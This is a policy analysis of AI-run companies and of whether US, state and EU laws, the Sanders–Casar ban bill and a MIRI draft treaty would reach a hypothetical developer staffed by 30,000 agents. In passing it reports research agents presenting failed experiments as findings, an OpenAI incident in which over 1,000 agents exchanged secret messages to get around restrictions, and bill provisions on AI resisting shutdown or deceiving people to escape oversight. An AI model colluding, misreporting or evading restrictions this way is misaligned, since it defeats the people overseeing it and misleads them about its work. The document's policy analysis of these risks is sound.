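The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments, collected reviews by email and produced complete papers. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People gave the agents no research ideas and intervened three times: to fix a bug in the agents' software, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft.

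The agents had reasonable ideas, close to those the original authors started with. But they gave up on the ambitious ones after small, weak tests, then wrote up the failures as if they were findings. In the tables project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

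The most worrying result for a company run by agents is how the agents responded to criticism. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept the same basic plan. Both agents also gave too much weight to one outside AI reviewer that was more lenient than the others. Having agents check one another's output is of limited use if the agent in charge can't identify which objections require starting over.

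Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Some graders may have preferred their own approach to the question. A better model might do better, although GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the papers.

A more serious reservation is that Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research of this kind. Much of that development may be incremental, as Anthropic argues. METR's result suggests this is at least partly true, because Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while its agents were still mainly assistants. An AI developer with no human researchers might therefore make poor scientific decisions and still produce better models.

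### An agent in charge of a shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small vending machine in Anthropic's office, an experiment they called Project Vend. Claude had to choose stock that employees would want, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

Claude ran parts of the business competently. It identified a demand for speciality drinks, found suppliers and adjusted its stock to suit its customers. But by the end of the month the business had lost money. Claude sold novelty metal cubes for less than they cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

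Anthropic repeated the experiment months later with better models, better tools and a second agent as "CEO". The shop did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the agent failed unpredictably and that users could easily exploit it. The contrast between the two offices also suggests that a successful trial in one place is weak evidence that a trial elsewhere will succeed. A human shopkeeper can also be cheated, but would probably notice early on.

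These trials used models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now. They are also a poor guide to whether an automated company would survive, because a company can keep losing money as long as someone covers the losses. Investors already pay for at least half of the example company's research, and if they believed in that research, the company could run its customer business badly for years.

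A company's internal operations may also be easier for agents to run, because the people they deal with there want them to succeed. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took their problems to coding agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. This change didn't require a decision to automate technical support, because researchers chose to use the agents themselves.

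### Could agents take over management?

The second phase of Project Vend had an AI chief executive, but Anthropic also improved the models and tools, so any of these changes could explain the better results. The loss at the *Wall Street Journal* does show that putting one agent in charge of another didn't make the shop reliable.

The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also had to manage their own projects, and they did it badly. They could see how much time and money they had left, and the instructions encouraged them to use it. Yet both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, on papers they themselves rated below the standard for acceptance. Both also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review. Dwarkesh Patel's imagined firm would gain much of its advantage by spending heavily on computing for its most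 important decisions, but these agents didn't see that they needed to use more of it.

Software has taken over supervision more completely than any other part of management. In August, Anthropic's automated monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions, too many for any team of human managers to review individually, and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. But blocking dangerous commands is a much narrower job than deciding which projects to fund, and Anthropic has not reported that an AI makes those funding decisions.

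The available measures therefore describe some degrees of automation much better than others. Over 90% of Anthropic's research is at AL3 or above, so the company has clearly gone beyond "AI assists", and the growing share at AL4 reflects how much its researchers delegate. To show that a company had reached "AI manages", someone would need to measure who starts projects, who divides up the computing budget and who decides when to end an experiment. The closest available measure is OpenAI's figure for planning, which is very low.

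Neither a research index nor an employee count can show whether humans only own a company or also manage it. Kolt's startup has no staff apart from its founder, but a human would still be managing it if the founder came back every morning to choose the goals and judge the results. A human could also be managing a firm that advertises having no employees.

### How much can an outsider check?

Anthropic and OpenAI both measured their own research, and each used AI for some of the judging. Kirgis and colleagues worked independently, but they tested agents outside a company, on academic papers. METR was independent and had access to a real developer, but it relied on Anthropic's data.

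Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts, in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that this makes METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is fair, particularly for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but the public has to take the most important conclusions on trust.

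Access doesn't remove all disagreement either. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. A separate METR paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the company's models had crossed that threshold by 15 July, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A regulator trying to enforce a similar threshold would face the same uncertainty, probably with less cooperation from the company.

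Testing the models that companies sell would not require access to the companies, but it could miss much of what is happening inside them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research abilities of public models are becoming harder to measure. The models that most speed up a developer's research may also be unreleased. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had barely changed apart from one jump, but the results from internal models rule this out.

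Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators better access by embedding them in the company, where they would see internal systems and data much as its employees do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes measures that depend less on rating individual tasks. These include how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital (including computing power) instead of labour.

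The budget measure would easily identify the example company. If each of its 12 people earned $1 million a year, their pay would total $12 million, less than 1% of its $1.4 billion in research spending. An accountant could establish that without understanding anything about AI. But the accounts wouldn't show how many of the important decisions those 12 people made.

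## Would current laws and ban proposals reach such a company?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law in force that prohibits superintelligence. Their main AI safety laws put the heaviest duties on developers of very large models, and replacing staff with agents doesn't make a company subject to them. The proposal that comes closest to covering the example company is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026. The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI would probably not cover the company, because its models took too little computing power to train. The permanent ban might cover it, mainly through a rule about AI that speeds up AI research.

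### What the bill would prohibit, and whether it could pass

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from 3 September, Sanders and Casar propose that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligent AI. This ban would be permanent. They also propose pausing advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules.

News accounts of the bill describe a ban that goes beyond developers. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* lists acquiring and distributing superintelligence among the prohibited acts, and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds owning and funding it. If the example company's AI fell under the ban, the investors it depends on could also be breaking the law by funding it.

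Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard. The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress.

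Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors in the House, asked her party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda on "day 1". But both bills were still in committee when Landes described her appeal in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Any bill that hasn't passed when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

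They would also need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill is therefore unlikely to become law soon in its present form, but it is worth examining closely because it is a detailed attempt to write the ban that the Statement on Superintelligence asked for.

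### The pause and the 10^25 threshold

The pause would cover "advanced" AI systems. The Standard says the House bill generally defines these as systems trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. The example company's largest training run used 8×10^24 operations, or 80% of that threshold. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. A 20% cut would bring the company's largest model under the pause, while an increase would leave it further below the threshold.

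Developers of covered systems would have to stop training, modifying and fine-tuning them. Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* mentions exceptions for removing dangerous capabilities and for disabling a system. Developers also couldn't deploy advanced systems they had not yet released. The pause has no end date and would last until the new department was fully staffed and had adopted its safety rules, which could take years.

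While the largest developers paused, the example company's agents could keep looking for more efficient designs and training new models just below the threshold. If they found a design that needed a tenth as much computing power, the pause could help this company, which has the fewest people watching its research, end up with a better model than its paused competitors without ever training a covered system.

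A limit on training also excludes the computing power used to run a model. The example company's total would be 8×10^24 operations whether it ran 300 agents or 30,000. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, however, the company's $1.4 billion research budget would buy about 10^27 operations, over 100 times its largest training run. These prices are rough, but they suggest that the company could afford to cross the threshold and stays below it because of how it spends its money.

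The result might change if a "system" can contain several models. Suppose the company's sales agents run on its largest model and its research agents run on another, which took 2×10^24 operations to train. Training the two models took exactly 10^25 operations in total, so a regulator could apply the pause only if it treated all the agents as one system. Extra copies of a model wouldn't affect the total, since they all come from the same training run.

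An ordinary business run by agents would be affected even less. It could keep renting a model already on the market, although nobody could fine-tune a covered model for it during the pause.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The bill also restricts precursor capabilities, abilities that could lead to superintelligence. Teknófilo lists six: substantially speeding up AI research, entering protected infrastructure without permission, resisting shutdown, helping with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, improving autonomously, and deceiving people to escape oversight.

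Accounts of the proposal differ on how strictly it treats precursors to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes one of these characteristics, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign to watch for. Teknófilo reports a procedure between the two, which is in practice a ban that allows time for a fix. The system would be cut off from the internet and would have to be put out of action within 30 days unless someone had verified that the capability was gone.

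HK01 reports that the prohibition covers any system that shows these characteristics, so it appears to apply even to models well below 10^25 operations. This prohibition is the clearest way for the bill to reach the example company, whose agents do its AI research.

Whether those agents "substantially speed up" research depends on the comparison. Without them, the company's research would stop, which makes the speed-up look infinite. Compared with a laboratory that had the same budget and a staff of human scientists, the company might be slow, in which case it would have automated AI research without speeding it up. This could happen if its agents wasted a lot of money by giving up on ambitious ideas as early as those that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

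Casar's explanation avoids this problem. In the sponsors' press release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he says that the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". That wording covers replacing human developers, however fast or slow the result, so it plainly covers the example company. He also told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams. But a court would apply the statute's text, and a sponsor's remarks can't add a missing clause. If Congress wants to cover companies that do a poor job of automating AI research, it would be safer to say so in the bill.

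The wording about speed could cover companies that are far from fully automated. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. If that speed-up is "substantial", Anthropic's models may already have a precursor capability, even though people there still choose the projects. A supporter of the ban might welcome that result, but it means the clause would cover both companies run by agents and companies whose scientists have excellent tools.

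The remedy would also affect the two halves of the example company differently. Cutting its agents off from the internet would stop most of the customer business at once, but research could continue on the company's own computers for the rest of the 30 days if it had the data it needed. Removing the capability would be harder still. Agents use the same skills to write training code and customer software, so the company would probably have to switch off its best agents.

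### How the definition of superintelligence changed

The sponsors narrowed their main definition in the three weeks before they introduced the bill. In the 3 September summary, superintelligence included AI with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A chatbot that writes, translates, programs and passes law exams about as well as people do arguably meets that test, so the first version might have banned products already on sale.

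The press release of 23 September sets the threshold at an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Stan gives the bill's wording as most domains or tasks, which is still a lower threshold than the "essentially all cognitive tasks" of the Statement on Superintelligence. An AI that outperformed humans on 51 of 100 tasks could meet the bill's definition, and its lead on those tasks could be small.

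Whether the company counts as a superintelligence could also depend on which humans the AI has to beat. The press release doesn't specify whether "human cognitive performance" means that of an average adult, a professional in the field or the best person alive. An average adult can't translate Hungarian or read an X-ray, so a single agent at the example company might already do better than that adult in most domains. Against professionals, a single agent might fail where the whole company would succeed, because the company could send each problem to a specialist agent and have others check the answer. There is no good evidence that the company would outperform the best person in each field.

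AI can also meet the definition by being dangerous. The September summaries include AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. The first summary also included "undermining" the government, a much lower bar, but the later press release drops the word. This part of the definition doesn't require AI to be brilliant across the board. A large group of agents might meet it more easily than the first part, since an attack on thousands of computer networks divides easily into separate jobs. But nobody could safely test whether a company can disempower humanity, so regulators would have to infer this from smaller tests.

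Finally, the definition extends to AI that someone could easily modify to reach the prohibited level, according to both the first summary and Teknófilo's account of the bill. Running more copies is about the easiest change a company can make. If 300,000 agents would be superintelligent and the company could rent enough computers to run them, its present 30,000 might already be illegal. But the same argument would cover anyone with a good enough model and the money to run enough copies, so a court would probably look for a narrower reading.

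### Can "an AI system" mean 30,000 agents?

The bill applies only to artificial intelligence, so it wouldn't ban Toyota. This also makes it difficult to apply the bill to the example company, which is a legal entity with employees and a board, not an AI system. At most, the group of agents inside the company, together with the software that connects them, could count as an AI system.

Under the US Dictionary Act, a federal statute that refers to one thing normally applies to several of them as well. The government could therefore act against a company that had built five banned systems, but it is much less clear that it could treat 30,000 permitted agents as one banned system.

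The Supreme Court rejected a comparable argument in *Niz-Chavez v. Garland* (2021). Immigration law required the government to serve "a notice to appear" containing certain information, but the government had sent it in separate documents. The Court held that "a notice" meant a single document and that the Dictionary Act did not change this. A defence lawyer could similarly argue that an AI system has to reach the prohibited level by itself.

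The comparison is limited, though, because people don't usually think of a notice as made of many notices, while a system is by definition made of parts. A telephone system, for example, contains millions of telephones. Engineers already use "system" for several models that work together. The better reading is probably that many agents can form one AI system if they are connected closely enough.

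The sponsors seem to have had groups of agents in mind. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, they justify the bill partly by an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 agents exchanged secret messages and worked together to get around restrictions. One of the messages they quote is "We should obey collective". It would be odd for a bill written in response to this incident to cover a single dangerous agent but not a dangerous group. But a press release is weak evidence of what a statute means. The bill also carries prison terms, and courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

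Deciding how closely agents must be connected to count as one system is harder than accepting that a group can count. A shared owner or a shared model isn't enough, since a cloud company may run agents on the same model for thousands of unrelated customers. One possible test is to stop the agents from exchanging messages and files and see how much of their combined ability remains. If 30,000 agents are each auditing a different set of accounts, almost all of it would remain, so there is little reason to call them one system. If they can design a new model only by working together, they would lose that ability, and a ban should cover the group as a whole.

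Under this test, the example company might contain a research system with several thousand agents and many sales agents that don't belong to any system, which seems sensible. Congress could mostly achieve this result by defining an AI system to include any number of agents that one party operates together toward a shared task. Without such a definition, a judge would have to decide which agents form a system, and the company could plausibly argue that each of its 30,000 agents is a separate, legal system.

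### The department and its charters

The bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban and write the rules that end the pause. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, according to Stan. Developers would submit their plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, Roll Call reports.

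According to Teknófilo, the bill would give the regulator access to a developer's processes, staff and infrastructure as well as its systems. This is the closest the bill comes to entity-based regulation. An inspector with that access could find out who chooses the experiments and whether anyone reads the results. Inspectors would presumably ask about both at a developer with 30,000 agents and 12 employees.

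But the example company would need a charter only if it built or sold AI above the 10^25 threshold. Otherwise, the department would have no reason to inspect it under this part of the bill, however automated its research was. The precursor rule would apply even without a charter, but the department might then have to discover the company's research from the outside.

By contrast, current federal policy under Executive Order 14409 rejects regulation it considers overly burdensome and rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, The Standard reports. The order does include measures on national security risks. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes an order from June 2026, probably the same one, that set up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. The example company could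 choose not to take part. Congress could still create a licence by statute, but federal agencies won't create one themselves while this policy lasts.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, regulates companies. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer whose yearly revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million counts as large and has further duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

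The example company isn't a frontier developer, because its largest training run is far below the compute threshold. Its $700 million in revenue would otherwise make it a large frontier developer. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total compute, so a company that kept training the same model for years could gradually cross the threshold. The example company would need a very long series of updates, or one large update, to cross it.

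SB 53 covers internal use, which matters for an AI developer that does not release its best models. A large frontier developer's plan must address catastrophic risks from using its models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks. These rules are well suited to a company that has automated its research, but they don't apply if it has done so with small models.

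New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives much the same result, because amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. The version the legislature first passed also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. It applied if the larger model was a frontier model and the distillation cost more than $5 million. If the example company had distilled its agents' model from a competitor's best model, it might have had a frontier model under that definition despite its low compute. Whatever audits Illinois' SB 315 requires, it would not cover the company either if its duties depend on the same compute threshold.

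None of these laws would prohibit the company, even if it crossed their thresholds. They require plans, reports and disclosures, but do not limit how much of its work a developer can automate.

Missouri bill SB 1474 would prevent AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company (LegiList, *Creates provisions relating to artificial intelligence*, 2026). The example company could probably comply by giving those titles to some of its 15 employees and board members.

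### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models. Most of its duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model that can generate text as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Training the example company's largest model took 80 times that many. If the company offered the model or services built on it in the EU, it would have to document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy.

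The stricter duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is nearly the same as the US bill's, and the example company is again 20% below it.

Unlike the state laws, the EU Act lets regulators cover a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk based on other criteria, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use. A model that ran a company with 30,000 agents would be a strong candidate. But the Commission would have to hear about it first, and the resulting duties would address the model's risks without limiting how much of the company it could run.

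The Act is weakest on internal use. Under one of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal rules, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights in the EU. The Act also excludes research and development on a model before it reaches the market. The example company could therefore have duties for the model behind its customer services but none for a better model that it used only to design the next one, even though the better model is the more worrying one at an automated AI developer.

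### A treaty that limits computing and research

The strictest of these proposals is a draft treaty that the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused on the risks of superintelligence, published in November 2025. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and allow smaller ones, with monitoring above 10^22. The treaty would bind a coalition of governments led by the United States and China, and each government would enforce these limits on its own territory.

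The example company's largest training run is eight times that limit, so a new run of that size would be illegal. Nobody would need to decide whether 30,000 agents form one system or whether the company is more capable than a person in most domains.

The company would also be hard to hide. The treaty would require governments to track clusters of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. On a cluster of that size, each chip would have to support 1,875 of the example company's agents, so the company would almost certainly need a larger cluster. The draft also prohibits research that advances AI toward general intelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. An AI developer with automated research couldn't get around this by using smaller training runs, because finding more efficient designs is the kind of research the treaty is meant to stop.

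This approach has major drawbacks. A limit of 10^24 operations would have ruled out some models that Meta gave away in 2024, and many people would object to a general prohibition on research, particularly one that also covers universities. MIRI's team acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. The treaty would also end only the example company's automated research, since agents running on existing models could probably continue to serve customers in monitored data centres, even with no human managers.

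The table gives the result for the example company under each rule, with the parts of the US bill listed separately.

| Law or proposal | Regulated unit | Trigger | Internal use | Example company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban bill: pause | AI system | At least 10^25 training operations | Covered | Missed, unless several models count as one system |
| US ban bill: precursor rule | AI system | A listed ability, such as substantially speeding up AI research | Covered | Probably reached |
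| US ban bill: permanent ban | AI system | Exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks, or could disempower humanity | Covered | Unclear; depends on "system" and on which humans it must beat |
| US ban bill: charter | Organization | Builds or sells AI above the pause threshold | Covered | No charter needed |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Organization | More than 10^26 training operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Covered for large developers | Missed on compute |
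| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Model, with duties on its provider | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | Largely exempt | Missed, unless the Commission designates its model |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training runs, chip clusters and research | More than 10^24 training operations; more than 16 H100s or the equivalent; prohibited research | Covered | Research stopped; customer business could probably continue |

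## How could a law single out such a company?

Most of the rules that miss the example company miss it because they are based on the number of operations it took to train one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base rules on the developer instead, but they designed this for regulation, where a harmless company covered by mistake has to do some paperwork. Under a ban, that company would have to close. A ban on fully automated AI companies also needs a way to measure automation, which their paper doesn't contain.

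### The case for regulating the developer

SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations was a rough guess at the size of the models that would follow GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research finding ties that number to catastrophic risk. They accept that the law uses rough proxies all the time, but they object that training compute is becoming a worse one.

The first compute thresholds were based on the view that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, used about 99% of training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later training used 10% to 20%, and o1 also benefits from extra thinking time when it answers, which isn't part of training. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

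The operations are also hard to count. A developer may train a model on text that another model wrote, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the operations used to write that text count. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point. A future model might keep learning from its users after release, so that running it would also be training it. Automated research adds the problem of small models that a covered model helped to design.

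Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to catch saboteurs. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a very capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Together they could pose a risk that neither poses alone. The example company is an extreme case of this, because whatever danger it poses comes from how its 30,000 agents work together.

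A law could try to avoid proxies by applying whenever a model shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities. They wrote over a year before Sanders and Casar introduced their ban bill, but this is a good objection to the bill's precursor rule, because a company that never tests whether its agents substantially speed up AI research has no test results for a regulator to find.

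### What the $1 billion trigger would cover

The sample text in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper has two parts. The first defines the covered research as developing or training models on large, varied datasets with the "express or foreseeable aim" that they handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning or adaptability at least comparable to a typical human's. The second covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such research in the last calendar year or plans to in the current one. The word "foreseeable" makes it harder for a developer to claim that it only meant to build accounting software, and counting planned spending lets the law apply before the money is spent.

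This is a proposal for structuring regulation, not for a ban. The duties could range from occasional disclosure to the licences and constant inspections that nuclear plants face, and the two authors say they might disagree about which to choose.

A ban triggered only by $1 billion in research spending would cover far too many companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, and the ban would presumably close most of them, whether they employed 12 people or 5,000. Someone who wants to halt all frontier development might welcome that, but the law would not single out automated companies.

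Automation could also drop a company below the law's spending threshold. Suppose a developer spends $800 million a year on computing and $600 million on 600 researchers. It then replaces all the researchers with agents that cost $100 million a year to run. Its spending falls from $1.4 billion to $900 million, and the law no longer applies even though its research is now fully automated. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a variant that would fix this by counting only spending on compute. With a threshold of $700 million, that variant would cover the developer before and after the change.

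The authors seem more worried about dangerous capability outside large firms. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a law covering only the biggest developers would leave out most of the danger. They admit they don't have a very good answer. A second law could cover the smaller firms if there were only a manageable number of them. Otherwise, governments might have to restrict who can own or use such models, which would seriously reduce personal liberty, and spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. A fully automated developer that spent $50 million a year very efficiently would raise the same problem for a ban.

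Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid, in which the law covers a developer because of a model it trained, but the duties apply to its whole business. A developer would qualify by training at least one model with 10^26 operations, or with $100 million worth of compute. The example company meets neither condition, because its largest run used far fewer operations and cost about $11 million at the rough chip prices assumed earlier. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a legislature could combine the model test with a spending test. The law would then cover the example company if meeting either test were enough, but not if a developer had to meet both.

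### The reply from defenders of compute thresholds

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is currently the best metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight, because it correlates with both capabilities and risks. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats it as a way to select a subset of models. Under both proposals, compute doesn't have to measure danger exactly, because regulators would then examine the selected models.

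Compute is also relatively easy to define, measure and verify, as Toner and Fist note in their summary of a series of expert workshops. It is tied directly to hardware, so a regulator could compare a developer's figure with how many chips it used and for how long. Developers know the figure early, because large training runs take months of planning and need dedicated machines, so a regulator could step in before training began. Research spending is a less convenient measure because, although auditors can check the total, a company's accountants would make the initial decision about which part counts as general-purpose AI research.

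Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds as the best tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. A high compute threshold does exempt small developers automatically, but so does a high spending trigger, so this is a weak reason to prefer compute to spending.

LawAI, a legal research institute, considers compute thresholds better than developer-level ones for now, provided that the law combines them with other metrics.

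Developers could evade compute thresholds through creative accounting, as the thresholds' defenders admit. Toner and Fist compare them to the US rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticizes counting rules, recommended by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, that would let developers leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches of training.

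The defenders make a good case for using compute to decide which models to inspect. Compute is much less useful for identifying the example company, whose models are unremarkable. A legislature could lower the threshold to 8×10^24 operations, but the law would then also cover every developer that employs human scientists and trains a model with that much compute.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advises legislators to choose thresholds based on the outcome they want, and to replace the metric itself when it stops working. US law exempts some businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from keeping certain employment records, and gives extra scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets. These rules measure size because they are meant to treat large and small companies differently. A ban on fully automated AI companies would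 have to measure whether people still run the company.

### Three companies and five ways to measure automation

Two recent papers propose measures that could help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) lists 14 metrics, including how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions and which actions agents may take without approval. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) focuses on how far companies have delegated reviewing and decision-making to agents. Both papers recommend getting governments better information, but neither proposes a ban, so using their measures to trigger one goes beyond what they recommend.

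A useful trigger should cover the example company without covering companies that people still run or companies that don't develop AI. Two more invented companies make it possible to check this:

- The conventional laboratory has 3,000 employees and 6,000 agents running at once, and spends $5 billion a year on AI research. AI leads 26% of its research, the share that Anthropic reported for August.
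- The warehouse firm has 40 employees and 6,000 robots that decide for themselves how to fetch and pack goods. It buys its software and does no AI research.

The thresholds below are also invented. The figures for the example company that aren't already fixed are assumptions, including that it spends half of its research budget, $700 million, on running its agents.

| Measure | Law applies if | Example company | Conventional laboratory | Warehouse firm |
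|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research led by AI | Over 50% | 95%: yes | 26%: no | No AI research: no |
| Agents per employee | Over 100 | 2,500: yes | 2: no | 150: yes |
| Yearly cost of running agents, per employee | Over $5 million | $58 million: yes | $100,000: no | $15,000: no |
| Reserved decisions that a human signs | Under 100% | 100%: no | 100%: no | None arise: no |
| Planted bad proposals that humans reject | Under 50% | 15%: yes | 70%: no | None arise: no |
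| Output 30 days after all staff leave | Over 80% of normal | 90%: yes | 10%: no | 85%: yes |

A reserved decision is one that the law would require a named human to make, such as approving a large training run. It takes up two rows because a person can sign off on a decision without really making it.

### The share of research led by AI

Only the developer has the records to calculate this share, though an outside auditor could check a sample of them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a California state agency has recommended making developers report such figures. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate their automation for fear of government intervention. A ban would give them a much stronger reason to do so than a reporting rule would.

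A company could easily understate the AI's share of its research. It could have a person approve each intermediate step and then report that the AI only collaborated. It could also give its employees a lot of unimportant research, which would lower the AI's share of the total without changing who ran the important projects.

An average can also hide lines of research that run without close human involvement, which a ban would need to detect. Imagine a laboratory with ten lines of research, each made up of ten equal tasks, where AI leads 26% of the tasks. AI could be leading two or three tasks in every line, with people involved in all ten. But it could also be leading every task in two lines and six tasks elsewhere, so that those two lines run without anyone closely involved. Pistillo and colleagues would have companies report each category of task separately and flag any line in which AI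 leads every task. For a ban, that flag is more useful than the average, particularly if one of the two lines is the design of the next model.

The measure would wrongly cover a pair of graduate students who let agents run experiments on tiny models, so it needs a minimum size. It could soon cover conventional laboratories too. Anthropic's share of AI-led work has been rising quickly, and a laboratory could pass 50% while people chose every project, because AI-led work still has a human supervisor. A legislature could count only fully autonomous work, but then a company could avoid the law by having someone click "approve" at the end.

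### Agents and computing power per employee

A regulator could count employees from payroll records. Counting agents is harder because a company can choose what to call an agent. It could replace ten agents with one program that does ten things at once, and the ratio of agents to employees would fall by 90% without any change in the work.

The ratio is a poor guide to who is in charge, even if everyone counts honestly. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on a single mathematical problem, and they expect any ratio of humans to AI to be inflated from now on. A group of five mathematicians who did the same would have 2,000 agents each, nearly as many as the example company. Averaging over the year would lower the mathematicians' ratio to about 20 agents each, but it wouldn't help the warehouse firm, whose robots work all year.

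Ordinary growth would also push laboratories past a fixed threshold. OpenAI's ratio of agent workdays to human workdays rose from 3.1 in mid-August to 5.7 by November. At that rate, it would pass 300 (100 agents running around the clock for each employee) in under two years, though people might still be making all the important decisions.

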